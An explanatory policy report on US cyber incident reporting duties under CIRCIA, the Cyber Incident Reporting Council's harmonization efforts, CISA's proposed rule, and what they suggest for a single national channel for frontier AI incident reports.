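# Harmonizing cyber incident reporting under CIRCIA, and what it suggests for a national AI incident channel

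## Incident reporting duties and the search for a single channel

An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event that an organization sends to an outside party, usually a government agency and usually by a legal deadline. In the United States, reactor operators, banks, telephone companies and medical device makers must all file such reports, but under different rules. In 2022 Congress tried to create a single channel for reports of cyberattacks by passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which directs organizations in sectors such as energy, finance and transport to report serious attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The act also set up a council to harmonize the older federal reporting duties. The regulation needed to put the new duty into force is still not final. Three US states and the European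 Union have enacted incident reporting duties for developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, but those developers have no single federal office to report to.

### Recipients and uses of an incident report

A typical report identifies the organization, describes the event and its effects, gives dates and names a contact. The law that requires the report determines who receives it. CISA's draft regulation, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), surveys the existing American duties. Owners of commercial reactors report cyber incidents to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defense contractors to the Department of Defense, and owners of certain vessels and port facilities to the Coast Guard. Privacy laws often require notice to the people whose data leaked, and sometimes to credit reporting agencies. The recipient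 does not have to be the regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a 2025 study of how the state might govern advanced AI, cites aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration.

The most urgent use of a report is to warn others. If an attacker finds a weakness in common software, its other users can fix it only if someone tells them in time. Under CIRCIA, CISA must remove the victim's identity before it passes such information to other companies or the public. Because warnings quickly lose their value, laws with this aim set short deadlines. However, CISA acknowledges that an organization may get facts wrong in the first hours of an investigation, and that paperwork can take staff away from the repair.

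Learning takes longer and needs many reports. An analyst can reconstruct how one break-in happened by studying it alone, but has to compare it with many others to tell whether it was an isolated crime or part of a coordinated campaign. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that collecting AI incident reports does not reduce risk until someone works out the causes of individual events and compares them across cases. The paper also lists the purpose of reporting as a separate open problem, because the purpose determines what information a report must contain.

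Governments also use reports to hold someone accountable. After a cyberattack, the obvious culprit is the attacker, and police can use the victim's report to find and prosecute them. A medical device maker, by contrast, has to report on itself. It must tell the Food and Drug Administration when one of its products may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if the user made the mistake. The more the company fears the consequences, the stronger its reason to wait or to write as little as the law allows, and a late or sparse report is a poor basis for a warning.

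### Clocks, triggers and overlapping laws

Much of the argument about incident reporting concerns time. The *clock* is the period that a law allows for a report. Federal civilian agencies, for example, have one hour to tell CISA about a cybersecurity incident. The *trigger* is the event or state of knowledge that starts the clock. For those agencies it is the discovery of the incident, and under CIRCIA it is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Two laws with the same clock can therefore produce different deadlines. If an engineer notices strange network traffic on Monday morning but has no good reason to call it an attack until Wednesday morning, a 72-hour clock runs out on Thursday if it starts with the first sign and on Saturday if it starts with reasonable belief.

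*Harmonization* means aligning the definitions, triggers, deadlines, forms or recipients of several reporting duties. If two agencies both require a report within 72 hours after a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, they have harmonized their timing, though each may keep its own form. Where duties still differ, lawmakers can use *deemed compliance*, a rule that meeting one law's duty counts as meeting another's. Under CIRCIA's version, a company that must already send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar timetable need not report again to CISA. This exception applies only once the two agencies have signed an agreement and can share the reports.

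Federal and state duties raise a further problem because a federal agency cannot waive a state's law. Congress can displace state law with federal law, which is called *preemption*. A draft AI bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposes to do this for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress can instead set a federal *floor*, a minimum that states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which bars states from requiring more. Illinois gives an AI developer only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring. A federal 72-hour limit would leave the stricter Illinois rule in force if it were a floor, but would displace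 it if it were a ceiling.

### The attacks behind CIRCIA

Until 2022, CISA depended largely on companies to report incidents voluntarily. Two attacks discovered five months apart turned Congress against that arrangement.

In September 2019, hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the network of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to monitor their systems. The Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) describes the sequence. After a trial run with test code, the hackers began in February 2020 to hide a back door in a file that SolarWinds later unknowingly shipped to customers in its software updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The hackers then chose a smaller number of valuable targets for espionage. The Washington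 Times (2021) reported that the victims were nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

No government body had noticed the SolarWinds operation when FireEye, a private security firm, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020. FireEye later told SolarWinds what it had found. A reporting duty would not have exposed the operation any sooner, because victims can report only what they have seen, but it would have helped investigators work out the extent of the damage afterwards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in February 2021 that threat intelligence depends on connecting dots, and that the dots were held in different parts of the government and in private hands. Senator Mark Warner said in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters, Portman, Warner & Collins Introduce Amendment to Annual Defense Bill* that nobody was responsible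 for collecting information on the scope and scale of such incidents, and that voluntary reporting would not fill the gap.

The second attack affected the public directly. On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline learned that DarkSide, a Russia-based criminal group, had taken over parts of its computer systems and wanted a ransom. The company shut down a pipeline that delivers about 45 percent of the fuel used along the East Coast. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2021) describes fuel shortages and rising gas prices over the next five days, and a North Carolina school district that canceled in-person classes for a day. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin. The attackers reportedly got in with a stolen password from an outdated account.

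Colonial promptly told the FBI about the attack but did not call CISA, which learned of it from the FBI. Days later, Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, told senators that the FBI had informed his agency fairly quickly, but that he doubted Colonial would have made contact on its own. He also said CISA was still waiting for technical details, which he did not find surprising so early in an investigation. CyberScoop's *Colonial Pipeline didn't tell CISA about ransomware incident* presented his testimony as an example of a wider failure to share information, though the evidence is more mixed than the headline suggests. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, disputed Wales's doubt, telling Congress that the company would have called CISA if the FBI had not (Breaking Defense, 2021). Even on Blount's account, CISA would learn of a major attack on American infrastructure only if the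 company or another agency chose to tell it.

The Transportation Security Administration acted first, ordering pipeline operators on May 27, 2021 to report cyber incidents to CISA, which closed the gap for one industry. In Congress, Warner and Senator Marco Rubio were drafting a bill that would have given operators of critical infrastructure, federal contractors and federal agencies 24 hours to report. Jen Easterly, the nominee to lead CISA, told senators that voluntary standards were probably not enough and that the agency had to be able to warn other potential victims. According to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 added urgency by raising fears of attacks on American infrastructure. President Biden signed CIRCIA on March 15.

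The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, sets a duty to report a covered cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. It also created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council ("the Council"), an interagency body under the Secretary of Homeland Security, to "coordinate, deconflict, and harmonize" federal reporting requirements, but gave it no new power to regulate. Congress left much of the detail, including which organizations must report, to a rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft regulation, takes public comments and then issues a final version. CISA estimated that its proposed rule of April 2024 would cover 316,244 entities. None of them has to report under the Act yet, because the duty begins only on dates that the final rule will set. That rule missed its October 2025 deadline and was still waiting for White House review on November 10, 2026 (Mascellino,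 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

### The same problem in AI

States have acted before Congress on AI incident reporting. California enacted a law with reporting duties in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The laws apply to any company whose models are available to users in the state, wherever the company is based.

The three state laws cover few companies. They define a *frontier developer* as a company that trains a frontier model, meaning one whose training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. California and Illinois place heavier obligations on a *large frontier developer*, one with annual gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The EU's AI Act covers more models because its threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Crowell & Moring wrote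 in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded the American threshold, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies with something to report should grow more slowly, since one developer can train many models.

The state laws require frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents*, a term each law defines differently. The Illinois definition includes unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Reports under California's law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill text published by Sidley Austin, while Illinois reports go to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state attorney general. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) described the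 mandatory duties as narrow and fragmented across jurisdictions even before Illinois added its own.

No federal statute provides a channel. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, one of them with an incident reporting requirement, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, would set uniform national standards for incident reporting, but Congress has not passed it. The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

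Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model. Under the Illinois law, the developer would have to notify two state offices within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the theft had occurred. Its lawyers would also have to check whether the theft met the definitions in California, New York and EU law. If CIRCIA's final rule were in force and the developer were a covered entity, it might have to report the theft to CISA as well.

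It is debatable how heavy this burden is. Crowell & Moring consider the three state laws similar enough for a developer to run one compliance program built around the shortest deadline, and a company with billions in revenue can afford the lawyers. The government's loss of information is harder to remedy. An office in Sacramento could receive the first sign of a dangerous flaw, and officials in Illinois and Washington would not know about it unless someone chose to share the report. Congress had the same complaint about cyberattacks in 2021, when no single agency could see all the attacks on American infrastructure.

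A *single channel*, meaning one official recipient and one form through which a developer meets all its incident reporting duties, would address both problems. CIRCIA is the closest large American attempt at one. It began with bipartisan support, a named agency, a statutory deadline and a council devoted solely to harmonization, but more than four years later its reporting duty has not taken effect. What can designers of a single national channel for AI incidents learn from that effort?

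## Overlapping cyber reporting duties and the council created to align them

Banks face more federal cyber incident reporting rules than companies in any other industry. *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a July review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counts 48 regulations that require private companies to report cyber incidents to federal agencies. Fifteen of them apply to financial services, and a single attack on a bank can trigger several.

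Suppose a bank is chartered by New York State and its parent company trades on a stock exchange. At 9:00 on Monday, staff find their files encrypted and a ransom note on their screens. The note makes it clear that this is a ransomware attack, so every reporting deadline that runs from a belief or determination that an attack has occurred starts at once. On Wednesday, the parent's executives conclude that the attack is material, meaning important to investors, and at 15:00 that day the bank pays the ransom. On Friday, investigators discover that the attackers also copied customer records.

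| Recipient | Trigger | Clock | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's main federal regulator | Determining that a serious incident has occurred | 36 hours | Tuesday, 21:00 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Determining that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours | Thursday, 9:00 |
| CISA, once its rule applies | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Thursday, 9:00 |
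| New York Department of Financial Services | Paying the ransom | 24 hours | Thursday, 15:00 |
| CISA, once its rule applies | Paying the ransom | 24 hours | Thursday, 15:00 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Determining that the incident is material | Four business days | Tuesday of the second week |
| Treasury Department, as a suspicious activity report | First detecting the suspicious facts | 30 days, or 60 if no suspect is known | Wednesday of the fifth week, or 30 days later |
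| New York Department of Financial Services, as a written explanation of the payment | Paying the ransom | 30 days | Friday of the fifth week |
| Customers in New York, with notice to the attorney general and other state offices | Discovering the breach of personal data | 30 days | Sunday of the fifth week |
| Customers in Texas | Determining that personal data was breached | 60 days | Tuesday of the tenth week |

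The three federal banking agencies jointly adopted the 36-hour rule in November 2021 to provide early warning. A bank can comply with a phone call or an email. Since late 2023, New York's regulator has required a bank that pays a ransom to report the payment within a day and then explain in writing why it paid and what alternatives it considered. The parent company must decide without unreasonable delay whether the attack is material. If it is, the company has four business days to describe it to investors in a public SEC filing.

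Every state has its own breach notification law, and the laws that apply depend on where the affected customers live. A bank with customers across the country may have to check dozens of laws. New York set a 30-day notification limit in December 2024, and the same limit took effect in California in January 2026.

With CISA's rule in force, the bank would have to send five notices to three agencies within 78 hours of finding the ransom note. Today it has to send three notices to two agencies. The New York and CISA deadlines coincide here only because the ransom note immediately gave staff both the reasonable belief that starts CISA's 72 hours and the determination that starts New York's. If staff had seen only odd file activity on Monday morning, they might have formed a reasonable belief that afternoon and made a firm determination on Tuesday. CISA's deadline would then have come about a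 day before New York's. CIRCIA's exception for similar reports could exempt the bank from filing with CISA, but it covers only reports to other federal agencies, so the bank would still have to notify New York.

### The Council's inventory

Congress created the Council to deal with the federal part of this problem. Its more than 30 member agencies began meeting in June 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2023). "Everybody is desperate for some harmonization and standardization here," said its chair, Robert Silvers, then an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). On September 19, 2023, DHS published the results in a 107-page report to Congress, *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*.

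The Council counted 52 reporting duties under federal statutes and regulations. Of these, 45 were in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven were proposed. It called reporting duplicative when an organization must report the same incident to more than one federal agency. It mentioned state breach laws as a further burden but did not count them.

GAO and the Council counted different things, so the difference between GAO's 48 in 2026 and the Council's 45 does not necessarily reflect growth. GAO searched the Code of Federal Regulations for phrases such as "cyber incident reporting" and generally treated each part of the Code as one regulation, however many duties it contained. It cautioned that sorting the regulations took judgment and that another team might not reproduce its results exactly. Neither count measures how often a company files two reports about one attack. GAO called the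 requirements "potentially duplicative" because it compared types of requirement and did not follow individual incidents.

The Council's more useful work was comparing the requirements. They differ first in what counts as an incident. *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023) lists thresholds that range from "disruption" to "serious impact" to "substantial loss". Under some rules, including one for defense contractors, possible harm is enough. Agencies also disagreed about whether to count an event that a company is still investigating.

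Electric utilities show how much a reporting threshold matters. In the first four years of the industry's current mandatory reporting standard, utilities filed 16 reports, and none described an event that met the standard's own definition of a reportable incident, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an October 2026 commentary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. The Department of Energy collects reports from the same utilities on a separate form with a different threshold. A company with two such duties has to test every event against both definitions, even if it files nothing.

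Reporting deadlines vary even more. According to *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the federal deadlines the Council found ranged from one hour to 60 days, and some rules gave no number, only words such as "promptly". The duties below are in addition to those in the bank example.

| Who reports | Recipient | Clock | Trigger |
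|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities | Department of Energy | 1 hour for the most serious events | Determining that the event is reportable |
| Nuclear plant operators | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1 to 8 hours, by severity | Discovery |
| Pipeline operators | CISA, under a Transportation Security Administration directive | 24 hours | Identifying the incident |
| Defense contractors | Department of Defense | 72 hours | Discovery |
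| Credit unions | National Credit Union Administration | 72 hours | Reasonable belief |
| Telephone carriers that lose customer records | FBI and Secret Service | 7 business days | Reasonable determination of a breach |
| Hospitals and health insurers that lose the data of 500 or more people | Department of Health and Human Services | 60 days | Discovery |

Reporting deadlines of the same length can start at different points. A defense contractor's 72 hours start when it discovers an incident, and a credit union's start when it reasonably believes one has occurred. Simon and colleagues describe a third group of rules as more subjective, because the clock starts only when the company decides the incident is reportable. A company under such a rule can gain time by deciding slowly, unless the rule limits how long it may deliberate, as the SEC's does.

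Agencies require different information in incident reports depending on their interests. Those concerned with national security or public safety want technical details of the attack and its effect on operations. Privacy regulators want to know what data the attackers took and how the theft could harm the people affected. Submission methods also differ, but not because of these interests. Some agencies run secure web portals, others accept a letter, a fax or a phone call, and most do not accept another agency's form.

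Duplication can also arise within one industry. A telephone company whose network fails during an attack must report the outage to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). If the attackers also took customer records, FCC rules require a second report to law enforcement. Some carriers must also tell the Justice Department within 48 hours, under an executive order on foreign participation in American telecommunications.

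### What the Council recommended

The Council made eight recommendations to federal agencies, and the two most important were a model definition and a model timeline. Under the definition, an incident is reportable if it causes, or could reasonably lead to, a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a network; a disruption of the organization's business; the exposure of personal information about a significant number of people; or potential disruption of other critical infrastructure. The phrase "could reasonably lead to" covers events still under investigation. The Council also suggested that agencies consider excusing companies from reporting a data breach when strong encryption makes the stolen data useless.

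The model deadline is 72 hours after the organization reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. CIRCIA uses the same deadline and trigger. The Council allowed shorter deadlines for threats to public safety or vital national functions, and longer ones for breaches that expose personal data without disrupting operations.

For the bank, the model would move the first deadline from Tuesday night to Thursday morning, when CISA's report would also be due. The bank's federal regulator could then learn of the incident a day and a half later than under the current rule. Regulators could try to keep the shorter deadline under the exception for vital functions, since a large bank's payments arguably qualify. Such a broad exception makes the model easier for agencies to accept, but it also allows many of the existing differences to remain.

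The Council's third major proposal was a common form, with the same core questions for every agency and extra modules for agencies with special needs. The electric industry already has a modest version of this. According to Ampyx Cyber, utilities may use the Department of Energy's form to file the report that their reliability standard requires. However, a common form saves victims only some of the work if they must still send a copy to each agency. The Council therefore took the cautious step of proposing a study of how agencies could receive and share reports, including through a single online portal.

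The other recommendations cover how agencies should act during an attack. Agencies should let victims file a short first report and add to it later, and should delay public notices when publicity would help the attacker or endanger national security. They should agree on what terms such as "initial report" mean. They should also talk to each other before calling the victim, because companies had complained that separate calls from several agencies wasted time during a crisis.

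Some changes were beyond the agencies' power, so the Council made three requests to Congress. It asked for a law letting agencies adopt the model terms even where existing statutes prevent it. It also asked for authority and money to collect and share a common set of data, because some agencies may lack the legal authority to collect everything on a common form. Finally, it asked Congress to exempt incident reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. Reports to CISA under CIRCIA will be exempt, but a report to another agency about the same attack may not be, so a company concerned about secrecy has to consider the weakest protection among all the recipients.

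### The limits in the statute

The Council could recommend these changes but not impose them. The U.S. Code directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to lead it "in consultation with" the White House budget office, the Attorney General, the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity policy), the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector and any other appropriate federal agency. Under the next subsection, the provision creating the Council gives no federal body more regulatory power. The Secretary can urge the Federal Reserve to change its 36-hour deadline, but only the Federal Reserve can change it, acting with the other banking agencies if the three want to keep a common rule.

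The SEC exposed this weakness in July 2023, two months before the Council's report came out, when it adopted the rule requiring listed companies to disclose material incidents publicly within four business days. Wiley's lawyers considered the rule's timing and public disclosure requirements at odds with most other reporting rules, and feared that the Council's report had come too late to affect them. The president can order executive agencies to cooperate within existing law, but the SEC and the Federal Reserve are independent agencies with their own governing boards and statutory duties.

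CIRCIA also requires CISA to periodically review existing reporting requirements, in consultation with the Council, and to help regulators agree to share the reports they receive. CISA must do this only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the law sets no penalty for an agency that declines to cooperate. CISA is therefore responsible for finding duplicate requirements, but the other agencies keep the power to remove them.

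The Council may harmonize only "Federal incident reporting requirements", so state law is outside its mandate. Two of the three notices that the New York bank must file within 78 hours under current law go to the state. Those two would remain, along with the breach notices, even if every federal agency adopted the model. Simon and colleagues thought that federal success might persuade states to adopt similar terms. They may be right, but New York already had a 72-hour reporting deadline before Congress passed CIRCIA, and its regulator has since added the payment notice and written explanation.

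GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, published in July 2024, finds that DHS had carried out all 13 of the CIRCIA duties due by March of that year, including those concerning the Council. By then the Council had met, studied the problem and reported to Congress. This was enough to comply with the law, although it had not lightened any company's reporting duties.

### Adoption since 2023

No official record shows which agencies have followed the Council's advice. As of May 2026, DHS had not reported the status of its work on the recommendations, according to GAO's July review. The agencies' own rules suggest they adopted the parts that suited them.

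The Coast Guard's January 2025 cybersecurity rule for ships and ports follows the Council's model definition of a reportable incident most closely, but it requires operators to report "without delay" rather than within 72 hours. The National Credit Union Administration uses both the model's 72-hour deadline and its trigger for reporting, but it took them from CIRCIA in February 2023, before the Council reported. Other agencies chose different deadlines. In October 2023 the Federal Trade Commission gave the lenders and other nonbank financial companies it oversees 30 days to report a large data breach, which arguably fits the Council's exception for personal data. In November 2024 the Transportation Security Administration proposed a permanent 24-hour reporting deadline for pipelines and railroads.

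A pending rule for federal contractors shows both the influence of the 72-hour standard and its limits. A January 2025 draft would have required contractors to report within eight hours if they suspected that someone had gained access to certain sensitive government information. The June 2026 version allows 72 hours from discovery. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026) describes the change as a deliberate match with CIRCIA, although CIRCIA's 72 hours start when an organization reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the longer deadline but objected that contractors would still have to report to a separate contact at each agency instead of one central office.

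Commenters made the same criticism of CISA's own proposed rule, complaining that it took no substantial steps to align the new duty with existing ones, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), another alert from Wiley. The firm lobbies CISA on behalf of affected companies, so it is not neutral, but the comments are public. Aligning these duties was one of CIRCIA's central promises, but in February 2026, almost four years after Congress passed the law, CISA was still asking companies for specific ideas on when another agency's requirement should count as similar to its own.

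The White House pursued harmonization separately. In July 2023 the National Cyber Director asked the public how the government could align its rules on the cybersecurity measures companies must take, such as access controls and audits, but left incident reporting to the Council. The director's office published a summary of the responses in June 2024. In April 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum that gave the director a coordinating role and required DHS to produce a harmonization plan by April 2025. CISA officials told GAO that work under the memorandum stopped after President Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy in March 2025. The review was still under way in June 2026.

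The FCC relaunched a voluntary forum for regulators, including independent agencies, in 2022, but it has also been inactive since late 2024. The administration promised to streamline regulation in a new national cyber strategy in March 2026, but by July it had not published a plan for carrying out the strategy. GAO sent questions to the National Cyber Director's office in September 2025 and June 2026 and received no answers. In September 2026 the director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CISA's final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA has not yet published the rule, so companies cannot check how well it fits those requirements.

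### What companies told GAO

In 2025 and 2026, GAO asked industry representatives how the overlap affects them. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) covers two panels held in May 2025 with twelve participants. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a March report with the same main title as the July review, covers a panel of seven held in September 2025. A final group of six, two each from energy, financial services and health care, met on July 16, 2026, and GAO published their views on September 28.

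Participants made much the same complaints at each panel. One participant in September 2025 already had to report incidents to a regulator within one hour and expected CIRCIA to require another report within 72 hours. Several argued that reporting takes staff away from responding to an attack, and one asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?" Small organizations have fewer people for either job. According to Ampyx Cyber, a few financial services participants in July 2026 described three deadlines for a single incident: 72 hours for the credit union regulator, between 24 and 72 hours for CISA under its proposed rule, and four business days for the SEC. The three agencies also define a reportable incident differently. Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, reported that participants from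 all three industries identified rules that made their work much harder.

The energy companies' account helps explain why no single regulator can solve the problem. The companies named eight federal regulations that they saw as duplicative or conflicting, but GAO's July count attributes only two incident reporting regulations to the energy sector. Many of the rules an energy company must follow were written for transportation, government contractors or listed companies in general. Most of the overlap could therefore remain even if the Department of Energy simplified its own form.

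The panels are good evidence of what companies find difficult but weak evidence of how much it costs them. GAO chose participants from organizations that had filed comments on CIRCIA or on the National Cyber Director's consultation, and organizations without complaints have little reason to comment. In GAO's report on the September 2025 panel, "several" can mean as few as three people. GAO acknowledged that the impact is difficult to estimate. Without figures for the hours spent on each duplicate report, Congress cannot tell whether harmonization would save a large bank a meaningful sum or only remove an annoyance. An extra form during an attack could matter more to a small water utility with no compliance staff than to a bank.

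### Bills for a stronger body

If the Council failed because it could only advise, the obvious remedy is a body with more authority. Senators Gary Peters and James Lankford introduced the Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act in July 2024 and again in May 2025. The bill would put the National Cyber Director in charge of a committee of regulators that would write a common framework for cybersecurity requirements and test it with agencies that volunteer. Regulators, including independent ones, would have to consult the committee before issuing new requirements. According to Mondaq's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization*, the bill also relies on reciprocity, so when two agencies impose a similar requirement on the same company, such as a duty to report an incident, one could accept the company's compliance with the other's requirement.

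The bill's duty to consult goes further than CIRCIA, which leaves agencies free to ignore the Council, but the committee could not overrule an agency. The SEC could consult the committee, disagree with it and keep its four-business-day deadline. The bill would also apply only to federal regulators, so the bank would still have its duties to New York. The Senate did not pass the first version, and GAO still described the second as proposed legislation in March 2026.

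Companies disagree about how much power such a body should have. On the September 2025 panel, several participants wanted Congress to give the National Cyber Director a clear mandate to resolve differences between agencies, and one favored a single entity with authority over regulatory consistency. Several others objected that such an entity might impose one approach on every industry without understanding any of them well. Hospitals worry about attacks that delay treatment, while power companies worry about attacks that cause blackouts, so each may prefer a regulator that knows its industry, even if dealing with that regulator is harder.

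### Different clocks for different purposes

The present arrangement has a better defense than institutional habit, since the Council itself accepted that agencies with different missions may need different deadlines. A banking regulator wants to know quickly whether a bank can still make payments, because a failure could spread to other banks. It needs little detail to start asking questions, so a phone call is enough. Investors need a considered judgment about the financial damage, which a company cannot form in 36 hours. Customers need to know whether the attackers took their own data, and investigators may need weeks to find out. A 72-hour deadline for all three would let companies tell the regulator too late and force them to notify customers too early.

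This argument justifies the difference between hours and weeks, but it gives much less support for the difference between 36 hours and 72, or between a determination and a reasonable belief. An industry source told Starks that the 72-hour standard was "largely a policy decision" and did not come from a study of what works best. The Aerospace Industries Association wants 30 days for contractors, while nuclear operators have as little as one hour. On GAO's September 2025 panel, one participant suggested that the government measure whether a report after 48 hours brings any economic benefit over one after 72. An agency that wants to keep its own deadline could use such a test to justify it.

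Having different purposes is also no reason for agencies to define the same event differently or to ask for the same facts on different forms. The bank could give its regulator a brief warning on Tuesday, a fuller account on Thursday and its customers' details a month later, all within one reporting system. The deadlines would still differ, but staff would have to establish and record the basic facts only once. The New York bank would get this benefit only if the state's regulator agreed to accept the federal form.

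## What CIRCIA and the proposed rule require

CIRCIA, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, sets the deadlines and the outline of the reporting duty. CISA's proposed rule adds the details, including how serious an incident must be to require a report. Until CISA publishes the final rule, the proposal is the best guide to what companies will have to do.

| Part of the duty | Fixed by Congress | Left to CISA |
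|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Only organizations in critical infrastructure sectors | Which of those organizations |
| What they report | Minimum kinds of harm, and two exclusions | How serious the harm must be |
| Deadline for an incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief, which CISA may not shorten | Guidance on what counts as reasonable belief |
| Deadline for a ransom payment | 24 hours from payment | Procedures for reporting a payment and an incident together |
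| Updates | Prompt, until the incident is over | What counts as substantial new information |
| Contents | A list of required facts | Further details |
| Records | A duty to preserve relevant data | Which data, and for how long |

### Which organizations must report

The statute applies to organizations in a "critical infrastructure sector", a term from a 2013 presidential directive. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* leave the remaining criteria to CISA's final rule. The directive names 16 sectors, including energy, financial services and information technology, but does not define which organizations belong to them. CISA therefore relied on plans that government and industry had written together for each sector, which define the sectors broadly. The food and agriculture plan covers more than 935,000 restaurants and institutional food services and about 2.1 million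 farms. The commercial facilities plan includes casinos, office buildings, movie theaters and zoos. CISA says the "overwhelming majority" of organizations belong to at least one sector, though law firms, advertising firms, think tanks and political parties generally do not.

Because sector membership rules out so few organizations, CISA proposed a size test and an activity test. An organization in one of the sectors is a *covered entity*, with a duty to report, if it meets either test.

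A company meets the size test if it is too large to count as a small business under the Small Business Administration's standards. Those standards use the number of employees in some industries and annual revenue in others.

The activity test brings in organizations of any size whose work CISA considers important enough. Every federally regulated bank, federally insured credit union, telephone company and internet provider would have to report. So would defense contractors that already report cyber incidents to the Pentagon, and companies that supply voting systems. Some activities have thresholds of their own:

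| Organization | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Water and sewage systems | Serves more than 3,300 people |
| State and local governments | Population of at least 50,000 |
| Police, fire and ambulance services | Serves at least 50,000 people |
| School districts | At least 1,000 students |
| Hospitals | At least 100 beds, or "critical access" status, which small rural hospitals can hold |

A national restaurant chain would therefore have to report because of its size, while a bank would have to report even if it had only a dozen employees. The activity list has no entry for food and agriculture, dams or commercial facilities, so an organization in those sectors would usually have to report only if it was large.

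CISA applies both tests to the whole organization rather than to a particular plant or network. A covered entity would therefore have to report a serious attack on any of its systems, including those, such as payroll, that have nothing to do with critical infrastructure.

Neither test mentions AI. A large frontier developer would almost certainly exceed the small-business standard for its industry, so it would have to report to CISA if it belonged to the information technology sector, which seems likely for a company that sells software services.

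### What counts as a substantial incident

A covered entity has to report a cyber incident only if it is a *substantial cyber incident*. CISA defines this by four kinds of harm, drawn from the minimum list in the statute. The first is harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems (whether they stay private, unaltered and accessible).

| Harm | Reportable | Not reportable |
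|---|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | An attack keeps customers from using a service for an extended period | A public website goes down for a few minutes |
| Serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operations | An attack noticeably raises the risk that a water plant will release a hazardous chemical | Antivirus software quarantines malware before it can run |
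| Disruption of business or industrial operations | A rural hospital cannot operate because ransomware has hit its medical records supplier | A business system is unavailable for a short time |
| Unauthorized access through a supplier | A tampered software update lets intruders into business systems, even if they seem to have taken nothing | An employee gains administrator access through a gap in the company's own controls |

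The antivirus example comes from CISA's general list of minor incidents, because the agency gave no examples specific to safety. The employee's access would become reportable if it led to one of the first three harms.

Any one of the four harms is enough, but it must actually have happened. The statute requires "the occurrence of" a harm, which CISA takes to exclude near misses such as blocked phishing emails, failed logins and routine network scans. The same statute created the Council, but its wording kept CISA from fully adopting the Council's model definition, which covers some incidents that have not yet caused harm. CISA used much of the rest of the model, some of it word for word.

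Congress specified that the first two kinds of harm must be "substantial" and "serious". It set no such threshold for disruption, but CISA reasoned that a minor disruption could hardly be a "substantial" incident and proposed to exclude minor disruptions. The agency asked the public whether the final rule should state this explicitly.

CISA proposed no minimum level of harm for reporting intrusions through a supplier. It argued that such an attack can have national effects even when each victim suffers little, and that it needs reports from many victims to see how far the attack has spread. Its main example was the SolarWinds operation. Under the proposal, any covered entity would have had to report if it found that intruders had used the tampered SolarWinds update to enter its systems.

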